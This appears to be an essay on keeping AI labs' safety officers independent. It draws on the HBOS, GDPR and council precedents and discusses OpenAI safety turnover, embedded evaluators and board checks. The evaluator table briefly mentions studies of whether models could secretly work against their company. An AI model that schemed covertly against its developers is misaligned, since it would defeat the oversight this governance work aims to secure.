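HBOS settled Moore's whistleblowing claim on terms that required him to stay silent. He broke his silence in February 2009, when he gave evidence to a committee of MPs after the bank had needed a rescue. Crosby denied the allegations but resigned that week as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator. HBOS pointed out that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated and rejected Moore's claims. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which made it an awkward choice to judge a dispute between the bank and its risk officer.

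Moore's warnings were largely about selling to ordinary customers, whereas the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in 2013 that the largest losses at HBOS came from lending to companies. But the commission also found that the bank's risk staff had low status compared with the people who ran its businesses. A stronger risk function might have caught the bad corporate loans too, whoever led it.

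Moore needed someone other than the chief executive to decide whether he kept his job, and an investigator who did not depend on the bank for business. He needed these more than access to the board, since by his own account he had already reached the directors.

### Rules against dismissal

European data protection officers, who monitor how organisations handle personal data, have some of the strongest protection. Under Article 38 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer may not instruct them how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. They report directly to the highest level of management.

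EU law forbids an employer to dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job, but allows dismissal for other reasons. German law is stricter and requires a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. In 2018 the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was reorganising and would use an outside provider instead. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may have this stricter rule, as long as the rule does not keep an unqualified or ineffective officer in the post. The German courts decided that the reorganisation was not a good enough reason.

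In *X-FAB* (2023), a company removed its data protection officer because he also chaired the works council, which represents employees, and it thought the roles conflicted. The Court of Justice said that a conflict exists if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided that chairing the works council did conflict with the role. Strong protection against removal therefore did not keep him in a post he could not do impartially.

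European banks need the directors' consent to remove the head of risk. This protects the officer from a chief executive who wants to dismiss them, but not if the directors want the same, because they can agree to a dismissal for almost any reason that employment law allows.

Until 2015, an English council could not dismiss its chief executive, finance officer or monitoring officer for misconduct unless an independent investigator recommended it. Ministers thought the process slow and expensive, and new regulations replaced it. Now the full council votes after hearing from the officer and from a panel with at least two independent members, but councillors don't have to follow the panel's advice.

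The change made it easier for a council to remove an officer who cannot do the job, but it also lets councillors who receive an unwelcome warning dismiss the person who wrote it. A lab board would be in the same position. At Anthropic, one solution would be to require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent before the board could remove the officer.

A lab's rule should also count it as removal to abolish the post, give the officer a new boss, or cut the team below an agreed size. Leistritz presented its decision as a reorganisation, and a chief executive who cannot dismiss an officer may try the same thing. Executives would find this rule annoying, because fast-growing companies reorganise often, but they would only have to explain the change to the directors and get their approval.

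### Turnover at OpenAI

OpenAI's preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks from its models. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down after about eight months. OpenAI announced neither change publicly. A director who met the head of preparedness every quarter would have seen Candela two or three times, which is hardly enough to learn how easily he became alarmed.

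OpenAI then put its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal led and whose leaders served one-year terms. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI had hired another head of preparedness earlier that year, who was still in the job in July.

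OpenAI's head of safety systems also changed. Johannes Heidecke took over from Lilian Weng in 2024 and left in July 2026, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. At the same time, OpenAI merged its safety and research leadership, so the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put safety under a research lead.

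OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the merger. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also said that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. If that happens, they may fix a weak filter months before anyone needs to write to the board.

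A safety head who reports to a research executive has to go around that executive to complain about research. Glaese would not count as the separate risk executive in the EU code of practice, because her post also covers research.

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July and moved its senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Jain. Both sides may be describing the same change, since people could keep their jobs while the team stopped working as a single unit. But a board needs to know which of these leaders has to warn it if the combined risk looks too high.

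None of these moves shows that OpenAI removed anyone for giving a warning. Candela said he had wanted to return to hands-on work. The heads of revenue and operations left in the same period as several safety leaders, and one of Axios' sources said the departures were a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is a separate dispute.

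High turnover among safety officers weakens their warnings even when they leave on good terms. Each new officer has to learn which researchers exaggerate, which tests are unreliable, and how to reach a director by phone. People are also less likely to confide in an officer who may soon leave.

### Shares and second jobs

Equity in the lab seems to give an officer a reason to keep quiet, and the strength of that reason depends on how the officer would lose money.

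Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion and its safety officer owns $2 million of its shares. In the invented example, delaying the launch until the filter works costs $20 million. That is 0.004% of the company's value, so the officer's part of the loss is $80. If investors take the delay as a sign that the lab is falling behind and the shares drop by 2%, the officer loses $40,000. An officer who was dismissed and lost two years of unvested equity would lose at least $490,000, on terms like those Ganz and Koch cite for an Anthropic engineer.

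A board should therefore deal with unvested shares first. It can promise that the officer's equity will keep vesting for two years after a dismissal, unless serious misconduct is proven. This is much easier than finding an officer who owns no shares, particularly at a lab where most experienced people joined years ago. Shortly before a stock market listing, the shares matter more because one bad headline could affect the price, so the board could also pay new officers in cash.

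Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) holds outsiders to a higher standard, saying that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, would fail that test badly. As chief science officer, he would probably also fail a test modelled on *X-FAB*, which would depend on whether the safety officer helps to decide what the company builds and how.

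A co-founder has advantages in the post, though, because he understands the models, colleagues respond to him, and a chief executive would find him very hard to dismiss. An outsider with no shares and no other duties could be independent but have no influence. If a lab wants a founder in the post, it should give a deputy without a research job the right to warn the directors separately.

### Other ways to arrange the job

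A fixed term makes removal less tempting, because an executive who dislikes the officer can wait for the term to end. A single three-year term would be longer than either of OpenAI's first two heads of preparedness served. It should not be renewable, or the officer will spend the last year trying to please whoever renews it. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves one ten-year term for this reason, but few AI researchers would accept a term that long. One-year rotating terms, like those OpenAI described for its advisory group, protect independence less because each leader soon goes back to working for the people they have just been checking.

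Officers also need a job after their term ends. German law protects data protection officers from ordinary dismissal for a year after they leave the role. A lab could offer its former safety officer a research post at the same pay and have the board, rather than the chief executive, approve the officer's appraisals for the first year.

The board can also set the officer's pay. The EU directive that covers bank risk heads requires banks to pay control staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how much the businesses they oversee earn. For a safety officer, those objectives could include prompt and complete reports to the directors. They should not include a target number of warnings, because that would give the officer a financial reason to issue unwarranted ones.

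Secondment would bring in an officer from a university, a government institute or a research group, with a guaranteed job to return to after perhaps 18 months. The officer could then upset the chief executive without ending their own career. But secondees don't know the lab's staff when they arrive, and by the time they have learned whom to ask, they are about to leave. Their home organisation may also want future work from the lab and tell them to be tactful.

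A lab can also hire an outside firm or professional as its officer, as the GDPR allows for data protection officers. A contractor has other clients and is less likely to share the staff's beliefs, but the lab can decline to renew the contract without calling it a dismissal. Contractors also miss informal conversations among staff, and a nervous tester may not want to confide in an outsider.

All these arrangements make the officer more independent of the company but less familiar with it. An insider with a long, protected term would know the company best, so this is probably the best choice for the officer. An outsider can then check what the officer tells the board.

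### Evaluators inside the labs

Since October 2026, the labs have begun to bring outside evaluators into their offices. Earlier arrangements gave evaluators less freedom. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit got a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that these investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often unreliable. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators' own report also acknowledged this weakness.

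In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. The arrangements that followed at OpenAI and Anthropic differ a lot.

| Evaluator and lab | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not known |
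| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm some information from staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of some alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The fourth evaluator at OpenAI, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's own researchers.

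Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers and office space. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on its lowest tier need its approval to publish. Both labs still choose their own evaluators, so one that is too critical may not be invited back.

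OpenAI's arrangement leaves out much of what an employee would know. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. In Head Topics' copy of the report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. A frightened tester would probably not approach Apollo on those terms. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

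In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the most serious gap for a board, because an evaluator could find a model well behaved without noticing that a manager had removed a bad result from the directors' papers.

The best idea in the OpenAI programme, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is that the board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to the committee. OpenAI pays for computing but pays Transluce no fee, so Transluce has no income from the pilot to protect. But it hopes for a follow-up in early 2027 with broader access, which OpenAI could withhold.

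Evaluators might also be tempted to go easy on a lab if they want to work there later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols. A long enough cooling-off period before an evaluator can join the company would reduce this temptation.

Embedded evaluators cannot replace the officer. Transluce's six weeks with a lab might fall entirely between launches, and nobody at Transluce has a duty to call a director as soon as a problem arises. But embedded evaluators can give the directors a second account of the same tests. If the officer reports that a filter works and Transluce finds that it doesn't, the directors will at least know to ask about the discrepancy.

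### Checks a board can run

Directors can learn a good deal about the officer's independence by checking for themselves, and they should not rely on written rules as evidence of it.

Twice a year, two outside directors could interview 15 testers, chosen at random and without managers present. They should ask each tester which result he or she would least like to see in a newspaper, and whether the directors have heard about it. If one tester in ten is keeping back a serious concern, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them will be interviewed. If only half of such testers would admit it, the chance of hearing a concern falls to 54%. One round without any concerns is therefore weak evidence that there are none, but the interviews take only a couple of days of the directors' time.

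The directors should also interview every officer a few months after they leave, when they have less to lose. The lab must first release the officer from any agreement that prevents an honest answer.

The company secretary can record when a tester first saw a problem, when the officer learned of it, when a director learned of it, and when someone responded. A long delay before the officer learns of a problem suggests that staff do not trust the officer, while a long delay between the officer and a director suggests that the officer is hesitating or that someone is obstructing the report. The board should look separately at delays in the weeks before a launch, when they do the most harm.

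The average response time can mislead because it leaves out unanswered warnings. Suppose the officer sends ten warnings, and the directors answer eight within a day but still haven't answered the other two after 40 days. The average would be less than a day. The report should therefore always include the age of the oldest unanswered warning.

The board can test whether warnings reach it by planting a false bad result. The chair and an auditor would agree on an invented test failure, give it to one tester to report, and time how long it takes to reach the board. They would keep it away from live products and reveal the truth before anyone cancelled a launch. Companies already test their own staff with fake phishing emails in much the same way.

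Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when, so that they do not feel tricked. People may start to dismiss real warnings as drills, so the tests should be rare and everyone should have to treat each warning as real. But rare tests catch only severe faults. If three warnings in ten get lost, two test warnings would both get through 49% of the time, and the board would need nine tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. It can get more evidence by tracing how far up the organization past test failures were reported.

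An internal auditor who reports to the board can check the whole system, including the officer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, which includes escalation and the power to override safety decisions. Governance audits are the cheapest and disrupt releases least. The paper favours having an employee lead the audit and bring in outside specialists. The employee can see secrets that the company would not show a contractor, and the specialists have less to fear from the company's executives.

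The paper also expects the results of governance audits to stay valid longest, because governance structures rarely change. That seems too optimistic for a lab like OpenAI, where the reporting line for safety changed in July 2026 and several senior safety staff left within weeks. These changes would have made an audit from June out of date. The auditor should therefore repeat the relevant checks every year and after every reorganisation.

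Auditors should also check whether people who gave warnings were promoted in the next two years, and whether they still work at the lab. Small numbers make the results hard to judge. If 20% of a lab's staff leave each year, 36% will have left after two years. At that rate, if five people gave warnings, there is about a one in four chance that three or more of them would leave even if their warnings had no effect on whether they stayed. The auditor would have to call the people who left and ask why.
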